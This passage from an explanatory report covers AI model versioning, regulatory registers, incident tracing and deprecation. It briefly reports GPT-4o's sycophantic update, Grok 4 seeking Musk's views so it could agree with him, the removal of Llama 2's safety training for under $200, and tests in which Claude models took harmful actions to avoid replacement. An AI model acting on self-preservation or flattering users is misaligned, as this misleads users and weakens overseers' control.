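| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Users | Full text sent at each turn |
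| Claude Code, length limit | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Anthropic, after complaints | System prompt version |
| Codex, rerouting | Unknown, February 2026 | A user | Model name in each response |

### What a record of the weights leaves out

A hash of the weights would probably have helped only with the Codex case, where another model answered. The reason is easy to write down. Let *W* be the weights, *S* the rest of the serving stack, and *E* whatever the system reads from outside, such as search results. The distribution of answers to a prompt *x* is then some function

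P(y | x) = F(*W*, *S*, *E*, *x*).

Fixing *W* keeps the answers the same only if *S* and *E* also stay the same. A company can record *S* in as much detail as it likes. It cannot record *E* in advance, as Grok's surname problem shows, but it can save each answer with the pages the system retrieved for it.

Published system prompts record one part of *S*. Anthropic publishes its prompts for the Claude chat app as one long page. Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, split them into separate files with a git history, which makes versions easier to compare. These prompts would not have helped anyone find the length limit in Claude Code, because they are for the chat app. xAI's experience in July 2025 suggests that companies should publish the final assembled text that the model receives, because even a perfectly maintained file of the main prompt would have missed instructions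 that another part of the code added.

### Recorded changes with unknown effects

A complete record would show what changed and when, but readers would still have to find out what the change does. Anthropic knew the exact wording of the length limit in its prompt and tested it for several weeks without seeing any decline. It removed prompt lines one by one and ran a broader set of tests only after users complained, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop.

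Even when a test shows a difference, people can misread it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in July 2023. OpenAI had given the versions different dated names, so it was clear that something had changed. The first draft reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model less capable.

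The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". A model that always says "prime" scores 100% on a test of only primes, and one that always says "composite" scores 0%, though neither can tell primes from composites. Both would score 50% on an even mix. The paper had also reported that far fewer of the June version's programs ran. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this version put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure even if the code was correct.

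Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and still found a fall, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of it to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. So the objection explains much of the original result but probably not all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor usefully distinguish capability (what a model can do with a suitable prompt) from behaviour (what it does with a given prompt). A company whose software depended on the old code format had a real problem in June 2023, even if GPT-4 could program as well as before. Michaelov and colleagues note that the two versions of GPT-3.5 in the study are no longer available, so nobody can rerun that part.

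### An unchanged version on an untested task

Some bad behaviour does not come from a change to the model. Within days of Grok 4's release in July 2025, users found that it sometimes searched X for the views of Elon Musk, xAI's founder, before answering questions on controversial topics. xAI did not blame an update. It said that when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree with the company.

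An evaluator could have had a perfect record of Grok 4, confirmed that the service was running the same version, and still missed this habit if none of the tests asked for the model's opinion. More tests of the same kind would not have helped. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on such tasks is below about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 tests. But suppose that a share *q* of real requests is of a kind that the tests left out. The model might fail on all of those, so the overall failure rate could be as high as

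(1 − *q*) × 3/*n* + *q*.

With *q* at 2% and 300 tests, this is about 3%. It stays above 2% no matter how many tests of the old kind the evaluator adds.

### New commits, same behaviour

A record can also gain a new entry when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Willison created all the commits in his history of Claude's prompts in April 2026 and gave them artificial dates to match Anthropic's page, but none of them affected Claude. Correcting a README or splitting a weight file in two doesn't change a model's behaviour either. Anthropic also rolled back its new token-selection code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug on that model. A full record would list this as a change to Sonnet 4, but users may not have noticed any difference.

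Retesting after every such entry costs money and can create problems that do not exist. If a team runs 20 independent tests after each commit, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%.

A team might spend a week investigating whether a spelling correction caused harm. It can avoid much of this work by first checking whether the weight values, the text sent to the model, the settings or the software have changed.

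### Using records and repeated tests together

| | Test results stay about the same | Test results shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Record unchanged** | Earlier results probably still hold for the tested tasks | Something outside the record changed, or the shift is chance |
| **Record changed** | Any effect on the tested tasks is too small for the tests to detect | The recorded change is the main suspect |

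To confirm that a particular component caused a change in behaviour, the provider can restore the old version of that component, keep everything else fixed and rerun the tests. xAI and Anthropic both found the responsible prompt lines in roughly this way. Isolating the cause is harder when changes interact. Anthropic reports that its length limit caused problems in combination with other prompt edits, and testing every combination of ten edits would take 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 runs.

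The tests also have to run on the system that customers use. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. After the 2026 faults, it said more of its staff would use the public build of Claude Code. Customers usually cannot restore an old prompt or server setting, but they can run their own tests regularly and log the time, the tool's release number and the model name in each response. If the bad answers all come from one release or one substitute model, the customer can report a specific fault.

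## Government registers of models and developers

A company can often use its own logs to find which prompt or server setting caused a fault. Regulators don't have those logs, and for years they knew little about the most powerful models beyond what developers volunteered. Several governments now require developers to file information, but the rules differ in whether they cover a company, a model, a finished product or a document.

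### A proposal for national registries

In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues proposed that national governments keep confidential registers of the most advanced models. A developer would have to register a model before releasing it to the public through an API or as a download. Unlike a licence, registration would not require developers to get approval or meet a safety standard. McKernon and colleagues think it is too early for such requirements because the science of testing models is still immature.

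A model would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

- The developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train it.
- The training data contained at least 10<sup>14</sup> tokens.
- The model uses at least 10<sup>12</sup> weights at a time when running.
- The developer used at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and the model specialises in a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or demonstrably makes that field easier to enter.

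The proposal's numbers were meant to exclude every model released before 2024. An entry would contain many of the technical fields of a version record, along with the company's legal identity, its security measures and its plans for monitoring the model after release. Each version would have a unique name, but the proposal's summary of required information does not list file hashes.

To limit paperwork, developers could group similar models into a family, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets one registration cover several strengths of the same drug. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's most capable member by, for example, 20% in size, training compute, data or score on a test of dangerous abilities. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. Developers would check their entries twice a year. A model released more than two years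 after the family's first registration would start a new family. The proposal also suggests requiring a full entry for versions released after three years, but the two-year limit would already have placed those versions in a new family.

Developers who failed to register would pay a daily fine or a percentage of annual turnover. McKernon and colleagues put more weight on requiring businesses to check that any qualifying model they use is registered, just as US pharmacies have to check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. The public could search for a model's name but would see nothing else in its entry.

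Developers could also display a seal, which the proposal compares to the padlock in a web browser. But anyone could copy the seal, whereas a browser automatically checks a website's certificate before showing the padlock. Even a genuine seal would show only that the developer had registered a model of that name.

### The argument from other registers

McKernon and colleagues argue largely by analogy with drugs, chemicals and nuclear material. Their argument has roughly these steps:

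1. Governments register products that could seriously harm the public, usually before the public is exposed to them.
2. The registers are useful because officials can see what is on the market and whom to hold responsible.
3. Advanced AI models could cause harm on a comparable scale.
4. Officials know much less about these models than about other dangerous products.
5. A register of models would cost little compared with its benefits.

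If all five are true, governments have a good reason to register advanced models.

Governments already keep registers in other industries. The FDA registers food facilities, drugs and medical devices, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission registers products that contain nuclear material, and the European Union registers chemicals that companies make or import in quantities above one tonne a year.

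The analogy is weaker at the second step because most of these registers come with other powers, which makes it hard to say how much of the benefit comes from the list itself. New drugs need FDA approval, and the nuclear regulator inspects manufacturers. For dangerous germs and toxins, US officials also run background checks on key people. A model register without licensing or inspections would be more like an ordinary company register, another of McKernon and colleagues' examples. A company register names someone who can be served with a lawsuit, which is useful but far less than what the FDA does.

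Experts disagree about the third step, and the proposal itself says that existing models had not yet caused major harm. A register that costs little can be worthwhile even without much certainty about future harm. The fourth step is weaker now than it was in 2024 because Europe and several US states have since introduced reporting rules.

Four objections bear on whether the register would be accurate and cheap.

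Models change faster than drugs. A drug's active ingredient can stay the same for decades, while OpenAI redirected its `chat-latest` alias three times between August and November 2026. If developers check an entry every six months, all three changes could happen between checks. McKernon and colleagues considered quarterly updates, which the US Commerce Department had just proposed, but rejected them as too burdensome. They rely on the 20% rule to catch important changes between checks, but a new system prompt or filter changes neither model size nor training compute.

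**Compute thresholds age.** Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho and colleagues, whose 2024 study the proposal cites, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model with

10<sup>26</sup> / 2<sup>3</sup> ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations,

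and would not have to register the result on that ground. McKernon and colleagues accept this and want officials to keep revising the numbers until tests of capability are good enough to replace them.

The register might hold sensitive information that could leak, such as the locations of data centres, details of a model's design and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Governments have lost sensitive data before. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. Collecting less data would reduce the risk, as would storing only a hash of the most sensitive fields until an official needed to see them.

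Unlike uranium, a model's weights can be duplicated, and thousands of people may copy them on the day of release. If officials later find a serious flaw, they can use the register to identify who published the weights, but it doesn't help them get the copies back. People can also change their copies cheaply. In 2023, Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight model Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200. A user who looked up such a copy in the register would find the original model's name and might not realise that the copy behaved differently.

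Despite these objections, the proposed register would give officials a dated list of powerful models and a contact for each, but it would be a poor way to track how those models behave from month to month.

### What current rules record

| Rule | What it covers | What triggers an entry or update | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKernon proposal | Models, grouped in families | Public release; a 20% increase; twice-yearly checks | Officials; the public can check whether a model is registered |
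| EU model documentation | A document for each model | Release in the EU; later changes | Officials on request; businesses that build on the model get their own information |
| EU systemic-risk notification | A model | Reaching 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or learning that it will | The Commission, which has to publish a list of models |
| EU high-risk database | A system | Release of the system | Mostly public |
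| California's SB 53 | A document for each model | Release of a new or "substantially modified" model | Anyone, apart from redacted passages |
| New York's registration | A developer | Every two years; transfer of the model; material changes to the statement | Anyone can see who has filed |
| China's filings | An algorithm or service | Launch; changes to the filed details | The public can see basic details |

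**The EU AI Act** has separate rules for models and for systems built on them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as "general-purpose" if training it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The developer must write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request.

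Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A licence that requires extra permission above a certain number of users, for example, does not count as free and open-source. The exemption covers some of the models that people copy and modify most, although outsiders can at least inspect those models' files.

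A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a standard form for the documentation. Developers use it to list the public versions of the model it covers and, where available, to give evidence of authenticity such as a file hash or the address of the service. Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter also agree to keep old editions of the documentation for ten years after release. This comes closer to a version record than any other rule here, but the public has no right to see it.

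The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The second condition can apply before training ends, because companies plan their computing in advance. The notification includes the estimated compute to two significant figures and an explanation of the estimate. The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it current while protecting trade secrets, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. EUbusiness explains that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and that models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

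The high-risk database covers systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment and policing. Most entries will be public, but those for police, migration and border systems go in a restricted section, under the European Commission's *Article 49*. A company that uses an exemption to classify its system as not high-risk must still register it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept that duty in July but shortened the form, which no longer requires a summary of the company's reasons.

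The same amendment postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, which now apply to these uses from 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone the article on registration. The duty to register has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but companies probably have nothing they must register yet because the rules defining which systems it covers do not yet apply.

**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, does not create a register. A company that releases a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, must publish a transparency report on its website giving the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.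 The law does not require an API identifier or a hash, so a company can comply without stating which snapshot it tested. Companies may redact trade secrets but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

**New York's RAISE Act** requires the same transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and adds a register of large developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state had opened registration by November, according to the news site The Paypers.

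The registration rule in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a company to file a statement of its names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, but not a list of its models. A company could replace every model it sells without updating its statement, unless the state office that runs the register uses its power to require more information. The office will publish the names of the companies that have filed.

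New York's fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is about 0.07% of revenue. The EU's data protection law, which McKernon and colleagues cite as a model for fines, allows up to 4%. New York can also impose other penalties. A large company would probably file anyway, because the law bars it from operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement.

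**Illinois's SB 315**, signed in July 2026, also takes effect in January 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor with access to a company's systems might be able to check whether a published report matches the model in use, which a reader of the report cannot do.

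**China** started its algorithm register earlier than any of these. Convergence Analysis, in a 2024 survey of AI regulation, traces it to 2021 rules for recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion. China later extended the register to software that generates images, voices or text. The provider submits its name, field of use and an assessment of its own algorithm within ten working days of launch. Public chatbots also have to pass a security assessment, so for them the process works much like a licence.

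China's internet regulator has published lists of approved generative AI services since 2024. It also tells companies that build apps on an approved model to display the model's name and filing number. This is close to the check on users' suppliers that McKernon and colleagues want, but a filing number does not identify a particular set of weights.

### When a changed model counts as new

In the EU, a model that its developer trains for several more months and sells under a new name is still the same model. The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large initial training run and including everything the developer later does to it. The developer updates the documentation and continues its risk assessments. By this definition, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, would presumably count as one.

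In California, the same developer would almost certainly have to publish a new transparency report. Its New York registration would not change. Under the McKernon proposal, it would have to file a full entry if the extra training raised the total compute by more than 20%. Otherwise, it would only have to report the new name.

The EU's broad definition prevents companies from escaping a duty by renaming a model. Its drawback is that one legal "model" may include dozens of snapshots that behave differently. The definition is also unclear in some cases. For example, if a developer merges the weights of two models that came from separate initial runs, the merged model has two possible starting points.

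California requires a report for a "substantially modified version" of a model but does not define the phrase, so the developer is the first to judge whether an update qualifies. If it decides that the update is minor, it publishes no report, and outsiders may never learn about the decision.

Under the EU's separate test for high-risk systems, a modification is substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin generally have to comply only after a significant change in design. In China, a provider must update its filing within ten working days if the filed details change.

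Most of these rules would not cover a change like the one that made Grok post antisemitic replies in July 2025, because editing a system prompt uses no training compute and does not change the model's name. A regulator might still investigate the harm, but it would probably find no register entry for the change.

When somebody other than the developer changes a model, the EU mainly looks at compute. If *C*<sub>0</sub> is the compute used to train the original and *C*<sub>m</sub> the compute used to modify it, the person making the change normally becomes the provider of a new model when

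*C*<sub>m</sub> > *C*<sub>0</sub>/3.

Under the guidelines, the underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third rule is only an indication of that, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as the test itself. The difference matters in a case like Gade's, where removing a model's safety training for $200 falls far below the threshold but could change the risk considerably. Quantisation also uses hardly any training compute, so someone who publishes a quantised copy would normally have no duties as a provider.

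The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. It chose a relative threshold so that the rule would apply evenly to large and small models, because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute.

### A fine-tuned model in Europe and California

An imaginary company in Dublin downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, which the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The company fine-tunes it on 600 million tokens of job applications and sells the result to employers as a screening tool.

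The usual estimate, 6*ND*, gives

original training: 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations,

fine-tuning: 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (6 × 10<sup>8</sup>) ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations.

The original is a general-purpose model because its training compute is above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but it is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. A third of the original's training compute is 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>, more than 8,000 times what the company used, so the company does not become the provider of a new model. If it did, it would have to document only its own changes.

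If the company could neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines would instead set the threshold at a third of 10<sup>23</sup>, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. That threshold is 63 times lower in this case, because the original model's compute is so far above the 10<sup>23</sup> minimum for a general-purpose model. The company would still be well below it, but one that continued training on 100 billion tokens would exceed it. Developers that record their training compute therefore help companies that build on their models avoid the lower threshold.

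As the seller of a recruitment system, the company will have to assess the system and enter it in the EU database from December 2027. If it uses an exemption to classify the system as not high-risk, it will still have to document that decision and register the system on a shorter form. The entry gives the system's trade name, purpose, status and an identifying reference, but it doesn't have to include the commit of the open-weight model or a hash of the fine-tuned weights. A rejected applicant could therefore look up the tool and its seller but probably couldn't find out which weights the tool used to score the application.

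California's SB 53 requires nothing from the company or the original developer, because the model is at about one-sixteenth of the law's threshold for a frontier model.

If the original developer had used 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it would have to notify the Commission in the EU and publish a transparency report in California. The company's fine-tuning would be even further below the EU's one-third threshold. Its position in California is less clear, because SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

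On one reading, all 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations count toward the fine-tuned model, so the company has trained a frontier model and must file its own report. On the other, the law counts only the computing done by each developer, and the company has done almost none. The second reading seems more sensible for a small business, but the wording does not rule out the first. Under either reading, the heavier duties would apply only if the company's revenue exceeded $500 million, and below that threshold it would not have to register in New York.

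### Testing by the US government before release

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the US federal government about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The government has also tested models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart published test results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and for OpenAI's o1 in December. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

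The two published reports identify each model by its product name and release date, so readers cannot tell whether the institute tested the released weights. The tested and released weights can differ when a model is still in development during testing. OpenAI's system card for o1 says that outside red-teamers, who look for ways to make a model misbehave, worked on a "near-final" checkpoint. OpenAI then trained the model further to improve its formatting and instruction following. It judged that the earlier results still applied, which is plausible for changes of that kind, but outsiders cannot check this.

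Government testers may also work on versions that customers never use. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given the American and British teams several prototypes of its safety filters so that they could find weaknesses before launch. Early testing is better for that purpose, but judging the released product's safety requires a separate test, or at least a list of what changed.

The tested version of an open-weight model is easier to identify than that of a closed model. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 that it had run on downloaded weights, and anyone could get the same files. For closed models, CAISI could publish a hash of the weights it tested, and anyone could compare it with the company's hash of the released weights.

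## What version records are used for

Officials mainly use registers to find out who is responsible for a model. Researchers, engineers, auditors and buyers use version records for narrower tasks, and each task needs a different definition of "the same model". Access to old versions also depends on who holds the files. The company behind a hosted model can replace it for everyone at once, and its users cannot keep the old version. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep that version even if its developer later replaces or withdraws it.

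### Repeating research

Some results remain valid even if the model that produced them is lost, such as a mathematical proof that a model suggested and people checked. Michaelov and colleagues therefore consider closed models good enough for producing answers that others can verify and for showing that something is possible. But to reproduce a finding about how well a model performs, a researcher needs the same weights, template and settings, or at least a service with the same distribution of answers.

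Published papers often omit necessary details. Of the 43 studies reviewed in *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation*, 33 reported an exact model or version, 12 a full prompt, eight the date or period of use, and five the generation settings. Zhang (2026) objects in *Same Name, Moving Target* that a meta-analysis of mental health studies treated "GPT-4" as a single intervention, although the name covered several snapshots during the meta-analysis's search period. If the studies had reported when they used the model, readers could at least have sorted them by snapshot.

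Even a complete record is of little use once the provider withdraws the model. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) looked at 69 studies and found five fit for reproduction. Two reproduced partially and three did not reproduce at all, and retired models were a major cause of failure. Facchini's comparison of `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` in 2025 and 2026 will soon be harder to repeat, because OpenAI plans to shut that snapshot down on 14 January 2027. A third run would then need dedicated capacity, which OpenAI sells to some customers after a shutdown.

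A model can also become unavailable to some people before others. Since September 2026, Google has limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who have actively used them before. A researcher who ran a study on one of them can repeat it, but a colleague who doubts the result may not be able to.

The request format can change too. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version dated 2026-10-21 rejects any request that sets a temperature, so an old program can fail on a model that is still available. Failures can also come from a researcher's own software. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were structurally inaccessible. A 60-second time limit in the study's own program more likely caused the failures by cutting off models that reason at length before answering. Researchers should therefore record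 both the API version and their own software settings.

Researchers who use open-weight models can avoid most of these problems by keeping the files, their hashes, and a note of when and where they downloaded them.

### Tracing an incident

To find out which version gave a harmful answer, an investigator needs a log of the request and a dated history of what the provider was running. The investigator has to identify the complete configuration in use at that moment, which includes more than the model's name.

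In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives enough dates to work out which version a ChatGPT user might have been talking to at a given time.

| Period in 2025 | Version of GPT-4o that could have answered |
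|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Old |
| 24–25 April, during the rollout | Old or updated |
| 26 April to late on 27 April | Updated |
| Late on 27 April to 28 April | Updated, with a new system prompt |
| 28–29 April, during the rollback | Updated or old |
| After the rollback | Old |

The time of a conversation during the rollout or rollback is not enough to identify which version produced it. If OpenAI moved users back at a steady rate over 24 hours, a conversation six hours into the rollback still had a 75% chance of coming from the withdrawn version. OpenAI could identify the version if it logged it for each request, but outsiders have only the dates.

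Business customers can keep part of the record themselves. Anthropic lets API customers download their usage by model and by API key (the code that identifies the customer's program). The data shows which application used a model, but not which model gave a particular answer.

The only log of an open-weight model's use belongs to whoever ran it, and someone investigating a fake news article or a cyberattack may not know who that was. The priorities listed in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include tools for tracing harmful open-weight models and what people do with them.

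### Returning to an earlier version

To undo an update, a provider needs the old artefact, its serving settings, and some evidence of how it behaved. The restored version should have the same bytes and serving settings as before, so that its answers have the same distribution.

OpenAI's sycophantic update shows why a provider may need to restore an earlier version before it understands what went wrong. The company tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model, and evaluates the result. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

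The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI reversed the update in two steps. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, which was quick and reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new problems across the service. OpenAI could act without first working out which training change was at fault, but it presumably also lost whatever the update had improved.

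OpenAI's public account omits details that its internal records may contain. It gives no identifier for the restored version and does not mention whether Sunday's prompt change stayed in place, so a user with saved conversations from early April could not confirm that the same system was back. OpenAI also admitted that it had not proactively announced the update and that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates and to list the known limitations of each.

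Restoring weights fixes only faults in the weights. To fix faults elsewhere in the serving stack, such as those behind several of Anthropic's incidents, the provider also needs old prompts, settings and software releases. API customers can sometimes roll back themselves by requesting an earlier snapshot, if the provider still offers it.

### Warning users of a defective open-weight model

OpenAI could not have withdrawn the sycophantic update if it had published the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, states that there is no way to roll back all existing copies of a released model. Sites such as Hugging Face can remove the files, which significantly hinders casual users, but determined people can find copies elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

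A useful warning would list the hashes of the affected files, describe the defect and name a corrected version. People with an exact copy could then check whether its bytes match. Users of quantised or fine-tuned copies, whose hashes differ, would also need a reliable record of lineage. Suppose that 80% of the copies in use have a record that correctly names the defective parent, and that 30% of the people running those copies check for warnings. The warning then reaches

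0.8 × 0.3 = 24%

of copies, and the rest stay in use. The faulty Pythia checkpoints are a mild real example: anyone who had downloaded one would keep using it until they compared hashes or happened to read about the fault.

Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on a model's use are not reliably preserved when others upload modified versions. Safety warnings on the original model's page would probably be lost in the same way. A developer should therefore contact large hosting companies directly, since each can replace the model for all its customers.

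Developers have more control before they publish the weights. Z.AI, a Chinese company that co-wrote Tse and colleagues' framework, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. Selected security partners tested it first. The company then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights last. Until then, Z.AI could have corrected or withdrawn the model for everyone. If a developer finds after publication that a model is too dangerous, the framework can only recommend action by others, such as hosting platforms.

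### Auditing and enforcement

An auditor has to show that a finding applies to the version a company used. This requires a chain of custody between the tested and served versions, and a history of changes that the company cannot alter without detection. What counts as the same version depends on the rule being applied. The auditor can use hashes to check whether a company published a particular file, but has to compare a recruitment service's answers to decide whether it still discriminates.

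In an audit of a chest X-ray benchmark, Kozłowski distinguishes missing evidence from contradictory evidence. If a log lacks the model name that the provider returned, the auditor cannot attribute the results to a specific version, but has not shown that the wrong model ran. The benchmark's saved code, by contrast, contradicted some of the prompt labels. Kozłowski also found outdated model names in the public archive after correcting the manuscript, so the two could have given readers different accounts of the same experiment.

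A gap in a company's log usually helps the company rather than the regulator, unless the law requires the company to keep the log. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents also leave little time to reconstruct a log after an incident. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have committed to tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. The report said in February that it was too early to assess the code's effect. Incident reports would be much more useful if each identified the snapshot and the serving settings involved.

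### Purchasing

A buyer who tests a model before using it needs to know how long those tests will remain relevant. They remain relevant only while the distribution of the model's answers on the buyer's own tasks stays the same. The minimum record is the snapshot's identifier, its earliest retirement date, the notice period, and a list of what the provider may change without renaming the snapshot.

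OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. Preview models may get only two weeks. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 got six months. But on 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice for its remaining dated GPT-4o snapshots and for GPT-4.1, and it does not explain the difference on its deprecations page. Customers who have fine-tuned one of these models will lose their version on the day the base model is retired.

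Anthropic's notice periods have become shorter. An older edition of its policy, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months, with a footnote attached to the promise, and the current one promises 60 days. The published dates follow the same pattern:

| Model | Notice given | Retirement | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 181 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 76 days |
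| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |

A hospital that takes four months to approve a replacement model would have had enough time in early 2025 but would not have enough now. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each model, typically a year after launch, so the hospital could start planning for a replacement when the model is released. A contract with a fixed notice period would be safer than relying on a web page that the provider can edit.

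Buyers also have reason to ask what happens to requests after a model is retired. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, while Google has redirected requests for some deprecated Gemini models to their successors. Redirection keeps a shop's chatbot running, but a hospital is probably better off with an error message than with answers from a model it has not approved.

An open-weight model never expires in this way if the buyer keeps the files. But the buyer has to watch for defect warnings, because no provider will replace the model for them.

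### Retirement and preservation

Providers retire old models mainly because serving them is expensive. Anthropic says the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers. Storing the files is much cheaper. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

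Anthropic gives several reasons for preserving old models, including users' attachment to particular models and the value of old models for research. It also cites tests using fictional scenarios, in which Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other option, and, more speculatively, the possibility that models have interests of their own. Before retiring a model, Anthropic asks it about its development and use, and stores the answers with a report. The company does not promise to act on any preferences the model expresses.

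In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights ends if the company shuts down, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) objects to the way companies retire models, arguing that many older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired.

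The commitment is also limited for anyone who wants to repeat old research, because it covers weights but does not mention tokenizers, system prompts or inference software. Engineers would need these to make a restored model behave as it once did. Outsiders also cannot use stored weights unless the company offers the model again. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic has done this once so far, with Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat app, and to API customers on request. It has not promised to do the same for other models.

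*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes an October proposal from some GPT-4o users that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February. Publication would let researchers repeat years of work on the model, but OpenAI could not withdraw the published weights the way it withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

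The table gives the minimum record for each use. "No" marks uses that current public records do not support.

| Use | Minimum record | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating research | Snapshot or commit, prompts, settings, software, date | **No**, once the snapshot is retired | Yes, if someone kept the files |
| Tracing an incident | Request log and dated deployment history | **No** | **No**, unless the operator shares its log |
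| Returning to an earlier version | Old artefact, its settings and test results | API customers only, while the snapshot is on sale | Yes, if the user kept the files |
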